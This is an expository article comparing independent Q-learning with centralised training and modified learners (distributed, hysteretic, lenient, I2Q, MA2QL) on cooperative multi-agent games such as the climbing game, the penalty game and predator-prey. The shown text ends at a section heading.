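# Independent Q-learning in partially observable multi-agent games, compared with centralised training and recurrent value networks

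## What an independent Q-learner is, and what it cannot see

Independent Q-learning (IQL) trains a team of agents by trial and error. Each agent learns how good its own actions are from its own observations and the reward it receives, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The method dates back to Tan in 1993. It needs no communication between agents and little beyond single-agent learning, so researchers still use it as a baseline for more elaborate ways of training cooperative teams.

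Independent Q-learners do well on some large tasks and fail on some tiny ones, including a game with only nine payoffs. The failures have several causes, which call for different remedies: a value network with memory, a change in how the learner stores and reuses experience, or a training procedure with access to every agent's information at once. Telling the causes apart requires some precision about what an independent learner computes.

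### Learning the value of an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts in an environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the goal as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The simplest setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent sees the full state of the environment and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it.

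Q-learning keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Once the agent has seen the reward r and the new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the new state has value 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the error is 3.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35.

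An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover that another one is better. Agents therefore usually explore with an epsilon-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability, epsilon, and the highest-valued action otherwise. For a single agent that sees the state, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent explores enough and the learning rate shrinks properly.

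A table of values is practical only when states are few. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one value per action. It comes with two additions. The replay memory stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and the network trains on random samples from this store, so that one stretch of recent experience does not dominate. The target network is an older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, which supplies the value of the next state and so keeps the training target from moving at every update. With θ for the current weights and θ⁻ for the older copy's, training reduces the average of this squared error over the samples:

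( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

All of this assumes that the agent knows s. The tiger problem shows what goes wrong when it does not. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) uses a two-agent version. In the single-agent version, an agent stands before two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger, and it can open a door or listen. When it listens, it hears the tiger growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent can be 85% sure that the tiger is there, and after three in a row, 99.5% sure. The latest observation is the same in both cases, but opening the right-hand door is much safer in the second.

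Values must therefore depend on the action-observation history h, everything the agent has done and observed so far in the episode. The update stays the same, with h in place of s. Policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history (Amato, 2026, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*), although they do fine when the past holds nothing useful. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so deep learners usually compress them with a recurrent value network (DRQN), which carries an internal state from step to step.

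### A team with one reward and separate views

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which all agents receive the same reward but each has only its own observations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates each part of the definition with a small example. Two rescuers must find a victim behind one of two doors. Each hears an unreliable signal and then enters a door, without knowing what the other heard or where the other is going.

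| Part | Meaning | The two rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | Two rescuers |
| S, b₀ | The states, and the probability of starting in each | Victim left or victim right, half each |
| Aᵢ | The actions of agent i; one action per agent makes a joint action a | Enter left, enter right |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | No role, since the problem lasts one step |
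| R(s, a) | The team reward | 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, a penalty if they split up |
| Oᵢ | The possible observations of agent i | Signal left, signal right |
| O(a, s′, o) | The probability of each combination of observations o | Each signal is correct with probability 0.8, independently |
| H, γ | The number of steps, and the discount factor | One step; discounting has no effect |

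A solution is a joint policy, which gives each agent a rule that maps its own history to an action. Oliehoek and colleagues state that the agents do not observe each other's actions. They also do not observe the reward while executing a finished policy. The reward is for the planning or learning algorithm, and anything an agent may react to must be included in its observations.

A planner who saw both signals could expect a score of 6.0. The rescuers, acting separately, cannot reach that, and how close they come depends on the penalty for splitting up. If the penalty is 2, each does best to follow its own signal, and they average 5.36. If it is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so they do best to ignore the signals and always enter the same agreed door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both versions. A team that ignores its observations may therefore have learned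 well, and Garrido-Merchán advises anyone reading a benchmark to ask first how large the penalty for miscoordination is.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The fully observed problem is P-complete. The two-agent tiger problem, with three actions and two observations per agent, has about 2 × 10¹⁴ deterministic joint policies over four steps.

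A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, a probability for each possible state, and lose nothing. With two agents, this belief is not enough, because what happens next also depends on the partner's action, which depends on a history the agent has never seen.

The tiger problem shows this too. With two agents, a step in which both listen costs the team 2, and a step in which both open the treasure door earns 20, the maximum, according to *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024). When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and both agents hear a random growl unrelated to its position. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) points out that an agent that was listening cannot tell that this happened. If an agent has heard three growls from the left and its partner listened throughout, the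 tiger is on the left with probability 99.5%. If the partner opened a door on the third step, the probability is 50%. The agent's own history is identical in both cases, so remembering it better would not help.

### What the independent learner estimates

Independent Q-learning gives agent i a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its own histories and actions. In Amato's version of the algorithm, the agent starts each episode with an empty history and chooses an action, usually epsilon-greedily. It then receives the team reward r and its own observation oᵢ, and it appends its action and observation to the history, which gives hᵢ′. The update is the familiar one:

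Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

These steps repeat until the episode ends. The deep version follows the same steps but gives each agent a recurrent network, a replay memory and a target network.

No partner appears anywhere in this rule. Partners get in through the data, because both the reward and the agent's next observation depend on what everyone did. Amato extends an older analysis by Lauer and Riedmiller to write down what the learner ends up estimating. With a for the joint action and h for the histories of all the agents together, it is

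Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ P̂(a, h | hᵢ, aᵢ) [ r + γ Σ P̂(oᵢ | h, a) max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) ]

The outer sum runs over all joint actions and joint histories. Its weight, P̂(a, h | hᵢ, aᵢ), is the share of the times agent i had history hᵢ and took action aᵢ in training when the team's histories were h and its joint action was a. Inside the bracket, r is the team reward for that joint action. The inner sum runs over agent i's possible next observations, and P̂(oᵢ | h, a) is how often each one followed h and a. The last term is the value of the agent's best next action after the longer history hᵢ′. It comes from the same estimates, so it also averages over partners, at the next step.

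The first weight is the important one. It reflects how the partners happened to behave during training, including their random exploration and whatever they did before they had learned anything, so it is not a property of the game.

Suppose the rescuers score −20 when they enter different doors, and consider the first rescuer's value for entering the left door after a left signal. There is only one step, so the estimate is the average reward. If the partner always enters the left door, the value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If it always enters the right door, the value is −20. If it picks doors at random, the value is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −7. If it follows its own signal, the two split up 32% of the time and the value is −0.4. The correct value of the same action after the same observation can therefore be anywhere from −20 to 6, depending on the partner's policy, which the learner cannot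 see.

Now suppose that half the training data comes from a partner acting at random and half from the same partner after it has learned to follow its signal. The average is −3.7, which is right for neither. (A constant learning rate gives recent experience more weight, which shifts the mixture towards the later partner but does not remove the problem.)

With a random partner, entering the door opposite to the signal is worth −13, so following the signal looks better. Two independent learners that start by exploring at random therefore tend to end up following their signals, for a team average of −0.4, although agreeing on one door would give 0. This is an equilibrium, because neither learner can gain by changing only its own policy. Garrido-Merchán proves that every optimal joint policy is an equilibrium in this sense, but that an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount,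 so the loss can be much larger than in this example.

If all the partners keep fixed policies, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it gives the best response to those partners. If the partners' policies depend on memories that the agent cannot see, the problem is a POMDP whose hidden state includes those memories. But when everyone on the team is learning, the rewards and transition probabilities that each agent experiences keep shifting, so the single-agent convergence guarantee no longer applies. According to Amato, it is an open question under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges, and what it converges to.

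At least four separate difficulties are mixed together here.

- An agent does not see its partners' actions. It averages over them, and so it can undervalue an action that is excellent with the right partner action, an error known as overgeneralisation.
- The partners' policies change during training, which makes the environment non-stationary from the agent's point of view. Values learned from last week's partners, or from old samples in a replay memory, describe a team that no longer exists.
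- The state is hidden, so one observation can call for different actions at different times. A single agent has this problem as well, and memory is the natural remedy.
- The team reward is one number for everybody. An agent that did nothing useful gets the full reward when its partner succeeds, and one that acted well shares the penalty when its partner blunders.

The rescuers' problem lasts a single step, so a recurrent network could not improve on a plain table of values. The learners still miss the best joint policy, so a lack of memory cannot be the cause.

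### What the training procedure may see

A designer can avoid more or fewer of these difficulties depending on what information is available during and after training. Amato divides the field into three arrangements.

With centralised training and execution, one controller sees every agent's history and picks the joint action. The team becomes a single agent, and ordinary Q-learning applies to Q(h, a). The main obstacle is the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and each further agent multiplies that number by ten. The controller also needs constant, fast and reliable communication while the team operates, which many applications lack.

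Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the most common choice. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use all the agents' histories and actions, and even the true state. Each agent then acts only on its own history. One large family of CTDE methods uses value decomposition, which builds a single team value from per-agent values. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he counts a method as CTDE if it uses any information or coordination during learning that is not available during execution.

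Centralised training could lead the rescuers to the agreed door and raise their score from −0.4 to 0. It could not raise it to the planner's 6.0, because that score depends on seeing both signals at the moment of acting. Only the part of the gap between a team and an all-seeing controller that comes from poor learning is therefore a fault in the training method. The rest comes from what the agents cannot see when they act.

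Under decentralised training and execution, each agent's learning algorithm receives only that agent's history, actions and observations, plus the team reward. Independent Q-learning in its original form works this way. This is the only arrangement available when agents must learn during deployment, without first training in a shared simulator. Most methods of this kind still require some coordination, because they assume that all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time.

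Coordination can fail even when every agent's values are exactly right. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents that each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run may settle on the first symbol and another on the second. Each pair gets a perfect score, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0. A central controller avoids this by choosing both actions, and centralised training can fix a convention in advance, but independent learners have to arrive at one by chance as they train together.

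Many systems labelled IQL do not quite fit the decentralised description because they use parameter sharing, which means that all the agents use one set of network weights. According to *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), the network usually takes each agent's number as an extra input, so that agents can still behave differently, and training adjusts the shared weights on a loss computed over all the agents. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most multi-agent methods share parameters. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (2023) gives the common reason, which is that sharing improves sample efficiency because every agent's experience trains the same network.

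Agents that learn separately in the field could not share parameters, since they would have to pass a network back and forth. Amato therefore says that parameter sharing is not strictly decentralised training and classes it as a form of CTDE, even though each agent still acts on its own history. An experiment that compares "independent" learners with shared weights against a value-decomposition method is comparing two degrees of centralisation, and it gives little evidence about how learners with separate networks would have done.

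## The climbing game: why unseen partner actions lead to safe but poor choices

In the climbing game, two agents each pick an action, a, b or c, at the same moment, without the signal that each rescuer had. Both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell of a table, and the game starts again. There is no state to infer and earlier rounds don't affect the payoffs, so memory cannot help here either. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the game and the term "independent learner".

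| | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Anyone who could see the payoff table would choose (a, a), worth 11, but each learner knows only its own action and the team's reward.

### Averaging over an unseen partner

Without states, the Q-learning update shrinks to

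Q(x) ← Q(x) + α [ r − Q(x) ]

where x is the action the agent has just taken. The estimate follows the average payoff of x, which depends on what the partner has been playing. Early in training the partner plays more or less at random. In that case, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate, the row agent's averages are:

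- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

For the row agent, action a has the lowest average payoff even though it is half of the best joint action, while c has the highest even though it can never earn more than 5. The column agent's averages for a, b and c are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so it also chooses c.

These averages are correct, and an agent whose partner will always act at random should play c. But using them to choose an action is a mistake when the partner is also learning and could come to play a. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer a worse equilibrium to a better one because their actions in the worse one do well against arbitrary partner actions.

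Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. Suppose there were only two actions, a and b, with (a, a) worth more than (b, b). Against a random partner, the row agent prefers b only if (a, a) + (a, b) is less than (b, a) + (b, b). The column agent prefers b only if (a, a) + (b, a) is less than (a, b) + (b, b). If both inequalities held, adding them would make (a, a) worth less than (b, b), which contradicts the assumption. At most one agent can therefore be misled, and the other may then lead it back to a. As a result, test problems with two actions per agent can miss the difficulty.

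Suppose the partner plays a with probability p and splits the rest evenly between b and c. The row agent's values are then 26p − 15 for a, 6.5 − 36.5p for b and 2.5 − 2.5p for c. Action a overtakes b at p = 0.34 but overtakes c only at p = 0.61, so the partner must play a more than about 61% of the time before a looks best to the row agent. For the column agent, the threshold is 65%. Both thresholds depend on what the partner plays when it does not play a. The row agent's threshold falls to 31% if the partner always plays c at those times, and rises to 73% if it always plays b.

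It is thus hard for the agents to settle on a, because each needs the other to play it regularly first. Once both have settled on it, however, the choice is fairly robust. A partner that explores 10% of the time, choosing uniformly among all three actions, still plays a in 93% of rounds, and the row agent then values a at about 9.3.

### What the original learners did

Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). When the temperature τ is high, the choice is nearly random. As τ falls, the agent picks its highest-valued action more often. In their climbing-game run, they lowered τ slowly from 10,000.

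The agents first settled on (c, c), which gives a reward of 5. With the column agent mostly playing c, the row agent found that b gave 6 and switched. The column agent then found that playing b against b gave 7, and it switched too. They stayed at (b, b) because an agent that tries a on its own receives −30, and one that tries c receives 6 or 0. Individual switches had raised the reward from 5 to 7, but no single switch can raise it from 7 to 11.

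One might expect agents that see each other's actions to do better. Claus and Boutilier tested this with joint-action learners, which keep a separate value for each of the nine cells and also count how often the partner has played each action. With Pr(y) for the observed frequency of partner action y, such a learner values its own action x at

EV(x) = Σ Q(x, y) Pr(y)

A joint-action learner with a perfect copy of the payoff table and a partner that has so far played at random calculates expected payoffs of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 for its three actions, the same as the independent learner's. It has stored the payoff of 11, but when choosing an action it averages that payoff with the lower ones for the same action. In a simple game that paid 10 for matching actions and nothing otherwise, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones over 100 trials.

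The counts can even slow a joint-action learner. After a long spell at (c, c), the column agent has counted its partner playing c so often that it must see b many times before it responds. Claus and Boutilier found in early experiments that basing beliefs on a limited window of recent play helped.

Information about partner actions helps if the agent uses it differently. Claus and Boutilier tried optimistic exploration, in which a joint-action learner gives weight to the best payoff each action could yield with a matching partner. For the row agent, these payoffs are 11, 7 and 5, which rank the actions correctly. Their most successful version gave equal weight to this optimistic value and the ordinary expected value. It always reached the best outcome in preliminary tests, but these covered only one game.

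An independent learner cannot build the nine-cell table because it never observes its partner's action, y, but it also doesn't need to store a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Two equally good choices, and partners that keep exploring

The penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, adds another obstacle: it has two optimal joint actions, and agents are penalised if they mix them. The payoffs are 10 for (a, a) and (c, c), 2 for (b, b), a negative penalty k for (a, c) and (c, a), and 0 for everything else. Overgeneralisation can occur here too. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, a and c are each worth (10 + k)/3 on average and b is worth 2/3, so b looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to (b, b) virtually certain.

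Even if the agents overcome that and learn that a and c can each earn 10, they still have to choose the same one. If each picks between them at random, they incur the penalty half the time, even though both have the right values. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem. The two agents that had to send matching symbols faced the same problem.

Exploration makes both problems worse. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them is exploring at a given moment is

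1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores on a given step is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. An agent that plays its part perfectly may therefore get most of its experience from steps when another agent was exploring. To keep this chance at 10% with five agents, each can explore only about 2% of the time, which slows the search for anything better.

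Exploration can also make agents abandon a good solution. Wei and Luke show a run on a noisy version of the climbing game in which both agents ranked action a first after about 2,000 steps. They kept exploring, and the miscoordination penalties lowered their value estimates for a. By about step 2,500, they had abandoned (a, a) for (c, c). Wei and Luke found that switching to purely greedy play below a minimum temperature made this less common, but switching too early can stop exploration before the agents have found the best action.

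The usual remedy is to explore a lot at first and reduce it over time, but the results depend heavily on the schedule. Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary independent Q-learning on the penalty game with k = −100, starting at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. They counted how many of 1,000 trials ended at a best joint action:

| Factor per round | Trials ending at a best joint action |
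|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

Every row uses the same algorithm, game and payoffs. A researcher could have concluded that independent Q-learning cannot solve the penalty game or that it nearly always can, depending on whether they had tried only the first schedule or only the fourth. Tuning the schedule did not produce similar success in the climbing game, where the best schedule found reached (a, a) in 16% of trials.

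### Three changes to the update rule

If a partner's actions often cause low payoffs, a learner might do better to give low payoffs less weight. Three methods do this to different degrees, without needing to see the partner's actions.

**Distributed Q-learning** comes from Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. It ignores every disappointment:

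Q(x) ← max( Q(x), r )

Suppose the row agent starts with all its values at −30, the lowest payoff. It plays a and its partner plays c, so Q(a) rises to 0. The next time it plays a, the partner plays b and the team loses 30, but Q(a) stays at 0. When both play a, Q(a) rises to 11 and stays there. After enough random play, the row agent's values for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5, the highest payoff in each row. In games with several states, r + γ max Q(s′, x′) replaces r.

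Starting values matter a great deal because this learner cannot lower an estimate that begins too high. A tie-breaking rule is also essential in the penalty game. Each agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher value, so the pair stick with whichever good joint action they found first. When Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran the method without this rule in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, the agents ended at a best joint action in only 50.6% of trials. The same researchers' 2012 survey reported 100% with the rule.

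**Hysteretic Q-learning**, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, listens to bad news but gives it less weight. It uses a learning rate α when the payoff is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse:

- if r ≥ Q(x): Q(x) ← Q(x) + α [ r − Q(x) ]
- if r < Q(x): Q(x) ← Q(x) + β [ r − Q(x) ]

If α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and Q(a) is 5 when a payoff of −30 arrives, an ordinary learner lowers Q(a) to 1.5 and then needs five successes in a row at (a, a) to raise it above 5 again. A hysteretic learner lowers Q(a) to 4.65 and needs only one success to raise it above 5.

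Against a random partner, the estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections cancel. For action a this means 0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × [ (Q − 0) + (Q + 30) ], which gives Q = 6.67. The same calculation gives 4.76 for b and 4.17 for c, so the order is now right even though the partner's behaviour has not changed. The column agent's values are 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42, so it also prefers a. Both agents rank a first as long as β is less than about a seventh of α.

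**Lenient learning** ignores many low payoffs early in training and fewer as training continues. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) explains that early low payoffs mostly come from actions the partner will soon give up, and that low payoffs become informative once the partner has settled.

In Wei and Luke's version, every action x has its own temperature T(x). The learner always accepts a payoff that is at least as high as its current estimate. It accepts a lower one only with probability

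1 − exp( −1 / (θ T(x)) )

and otherwise leaves Q(x) alone. Each time the agent takes action x, it multiplies T(x) by 0.995. The constant θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1 and a starting temperature of 50, the learner accepts 2% of disappointing payoffs at first, about 22% after it has taken the action 500 times, and 95% after 1,000 times. It therefore begins much like a distributed Q-learner and ends as an ordinary one. An action that the agent has rarely tried keeps its high temperature, and so keeps the benefit of the doubt.

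Distributed Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learners all solve the original climbing game almost every time. The 2007 experiments, which used one exploration schedule throughout, found success rates of 12.1% for ordinary Q-learning, 95.8% for distributed Q-learning and 99.5% for hysteretic Q-learning. Panait and colleagues' original lenient learners reached the optimal joint action, (a, a), in about 992 of 1,000 runs.

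### When the payoff itself is random

Forgiving low payoffs makes sense when a partner caused them. It is a mistake when they are simply bad luck. Two variants of the climbing game, which Kapetanakis and Kudenko devised in 2002, separate the two cases. In the partly random version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal chance in place of a steady 7. In the fully random version, every cell does something similar:

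| | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays a | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| Row agent plays b | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| Row agent plays c | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

The averages are the same as before, so (a, a) is still the best choice at 11. However, a distributed Q-learner stores the highest payoff it has received for each action, which is 12 for a and 14 for b. It therefore prefers b, and later payoffs cannot change that preference.

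The hysteretic learner's balance points also shift. In the partly random game, against a random partner and with the same two learning rates, the row agent's balance points are 6.67 for a and 6.13 for b, so a is only slightly higher. In the fully random game, they are 7.03 for a, 8.33 for b and 6.67 for c, so b is now the highest.

A lenient learner overvalues a poor action at first and then recovers. Panait and colleagues trace a run on the fully random game in which both agents came to value b at about 14 and played it constantly. This lowered b's temperature, so the agents began to include its zero rewards in their estimate, which fell towards 7. The agents then turned to other actions. Because they had played a less, they still treated it leniently, and its estimated value became the highest and stayed there.

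Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each game, after tuning its settings for that game. These are the percentages of runs that ended at a best joint action:

| Method | Climbing | Partly random | Fully random | Penalty (k = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 99.97 |
| Distributed | 100 | 28.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 74.5 | 25.6 | 100 |
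| Lenient | 99.99 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 99.99 |

The order matches the calculations. Distributed Q-learning did not fail every time, presumably because some pairs settled on action a before ever receiving a reward of 14. The exact percentages are less reliable because they vary with the exploration settings. In the 2012 survey by Matignon and colleagues, hysteretic learners scored 82% on the partly random game and 0% on the fully random one.

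Lenient learning converges more slowly than the greedier methods, and its best value of θ ranged from ten million in the original climbing game to ten in the fully random one. Choosing θ therefore requires either a rough idea of how noisy the payoffs are or trial and error. However, Wei and Luke needed to adjust at most one setting per game, fewer than most of the rival methods required.

Another approach is to count how often the good payoff arrives. Recursive FMQ, short for frequency maximum Q-value, keeps an ordinary average Q(x), the highest payoff seen Qmax(x), and an estimate F(x) of how often that highest payoff occurs. It ranks actions by

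(1 − F(x)) Q(x) + F(x) Qmax(x)

In the partly random game, the payoff is always 11 when both agents play a, so F is 1 and the score is 11. When both play b, half the payoffs are 14 and the average is 7, so the score is 10.5, half a point lower than for a. Matignon and colleagues measured 100% success on this game and 58% on the fully random one. The method works only in games with a single state.

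Noise is harder to handle with more agents. Matignon and colleagues built a penalty game for up to five agents and ran ordinary independent Q-learning with a carefully chosen schedule. With fixed payoffs, it succeeded in every trial with any number of agents. With random payoffs, it succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents, 98% with three, 6% with four and 10% with five. Recursive FMQ succeeded in more than 90% of trials throughout.

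The same errors spread through games with several steps, because the value of an early action includes the value of what comes after it. In a game that Boutilier designed in 1999, the first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 7 in the survey's version, and a branch where both agents must then pick the same action. A match gives a reward of 10 and a mismatch gives k. With k = 0, ordinary independent learners found the better branch in all 200 trials. With k = −100, they found it in only 6% of trials, because the risk of a mismatch on the second move lowered the value they learned for the first. Distributed Q-learning found the better branch in every trial in both cases. When the experimenters replaced the safe 7 with an equal chance of 14 or 0, however, it chose that branch every time, because 14 is more than 10.

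Transitions between states can also be random. In one of Wei and Luke's games, the agents reach a good state 50% of the time if both play a, 40% if both play c, 30% for other combinations without a, and never if only one plays a. Every action soon leads to the good state at least once, so an optimistic learner has no reason to prefer any of them. Distributed Q-learning solved this game in 23% of runs and hysteretic Q-learning in 27%, compared with 53% for ordinary Q-learning and 73% for lenient learning. An optimistic learner treats most bad outcomes as the result of its partner's actions, and when that is wrong it can do worse than ordinary Q-learning.

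### Later decentralised learners

More recent methods try to separate a partner's choices from chance without looking at the partner's actions. *I2Q*, by Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu in 2022, does it through the next state. Each agent learns the value of moving from one state to another:

Q(s, s′) = r + γ max Q(s′, s″)

where the maximum runs over the states s″ that can follow s′. A move from s to s′ is the same move whoever brought it about, so this value does not depend on what the partners currently prefer. For each of its own actions, the agent then finds the best next state that the team could reach, and carries out Q-learning as if that state always followed. Jiang and Lu proved that this leads to the best joint policy, on the assumption that transitions are deterministic.

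In the climbing game, the row agent cannot tell the cells of the payoff table apart because they do not lead to distinct visible states. If they did, the agent could average the payoffs of (b, b) separately from those of (b, a), find that (b, b) averages 7, and correctly prefer a.

Best possible Q-learning, which Jiang and Lu proposed in 2023, is meant for random transitions as well. Its target for agent i is

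Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max E[ r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The outer maximum is taken over everything the partners might consistently do, and the expectation E averages over chance while they do it. This rule therefore keeps the best average, whereas distributed Q-learning keeps the best single outcome. In the fully random climbing game, the row agent would average 11 for action a while its partner kept playing a. It would average only 7 for action b while its partner kept playing b, even though that pair sometimes yields 14.

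To collect such averages, the agents have to keep their policies fixed for a period and change them at agreed times, so they need a shared schedule even though they exchange no data. Jiang and Lu proved convergence to the best joint policy for the full rule and for a version that reduces computation by considering one partner behaviour at a time. As in the penalty game, correct values do not determine which of two equally good joint actions to play, so ties need separate treatment.

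MA2QL, from Kefan Su and colleagues in 2022, changes independent Q-learning much less. One agent at a time updates its values by ordinary Q-learning while the others keep their policies fixed, so each agent faces a stationary problem during its turn. Su and colleagues proved that if each agent gets close enough to a solution during its turn, the team converges to an equilibrium.

Like the rescuers, agents that take turns learning can reach a poor equilibrium in the climbing game. If the row agent learns first, against a random partner, it picks c. The column agent's best reply to c is c. The row agent's best reply to that is b, and the column agent's best reply to b is b. The team stops there with a payoff of 7, after the same sequence that Claus and Boutilier observed. The result is poor because each agent improves on its own against what the other happens to be doing. Non-stationarity cannot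 be the cause, since each agent's policy stays fixed during the other's turn.

On larger cooperative benchmarks, Jiang and Lu reported that both of their algorithms did markedly better than earlier decentralised methods, and Su and colleagues reported that MA2QL consistently beat independent Q-learning. Turn-taking can therefore help a lot in tasks where the first equilibrium the agents reach is decent.

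*Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) combines multi-agent deep learning with instance-based learning theory, a model from psychology of how people decide by recalling similar past cases. These independent learners learned faster and coordinated better than the deep learners they were compared with on a task in which agents must transport an object together for random rewards.

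### What is known about convergence

Claus and Boutilier give a convergence theorem for single-state games that covers both independent and joint-action learners. The probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1 if the learning rate shrinks at the usual pace, each agent tries every action infinitely often, no action's probability ever reaches zero, and the probability of exploring falls towards zero. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach, so convergence to (b, b) in the climbing game is consistent with it.

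Convergence may also take a very long time, because an agent has to explore to move from one joint action to a better one, and the theorem requires exploration to fade to zero. Each further step towards an equilibrium therefore tends to take longer than the last. Very small learning rates are another option, which Matignon and colleagues consider safer than a shrinking exploration rate, but slow.

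Some modified learners have stronger guarantees when there are several states and every agent sees the current one. Distributed Q-learning provably finds the best joint policy if rewards and transitions are deterministic. Other independent learners provably converge to the team optimum under random transitions, while observing only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. *Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2021) proves that the team reaches an approximate equilibrium when each agent runs an algorithm related to Q-learning in stages, so that its surroundings stay roughly constant within a stage.

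None of these guarantees covers ordinary independent Q-learning in a Dec-POMDP, where convergence remains the open question that Amato describes. The proofs for games with several states require every agent to know the state, which agents may not know under partial observability. When an agent plays a in the climbing game and receives −30, there are at most two possible explanations, its partner's choice or bad luck. For an agent with a limited view, a third is that the state was different from what it believed. If so, ignoring the low payoff would mean ignoring its only clue to the mistake.

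## Predator–prey and other grid games: independent learners with limited sight

If a hunter that sees only a few cells of a grid moves left and catches nothing, its partner may have been in the wrong place, the prey may have made a lucky move, or there may never have been any prey on the left. Tan (1993) used such hunters in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the first study of independent Q-learning for teams.

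One or two hunters chase one or two prey, which move at random. On every step each agent moves up, down, left or right, and several agents may occupy the same cell. A hunter sees prey only inside a square around itself. Its only input is the relative position of the nearest prey in that square, or a default signal if the square contains none. A sight depth of 2, for example, gives a square of 5 × 5 = 25 cells, so there are at most 26 possible inputs and, with four actions, 104 values to learn. Hunters receive a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one.

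These hunters have no memory and do not see each other. A hunter that lost sight of the prey one step ago gets the same input as one that has seen nothing for fifty steps. Even so, independent hunters learned to catch prey in far fewer steps than hunters that moved at random.

Only the hunters involved in a capture receive a reward. When one hunter can catch prey alone, a hunter gets no reward for its partner's captures, which makes learning easier than with a team reward.

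### What Tan's hunters gained by sharing

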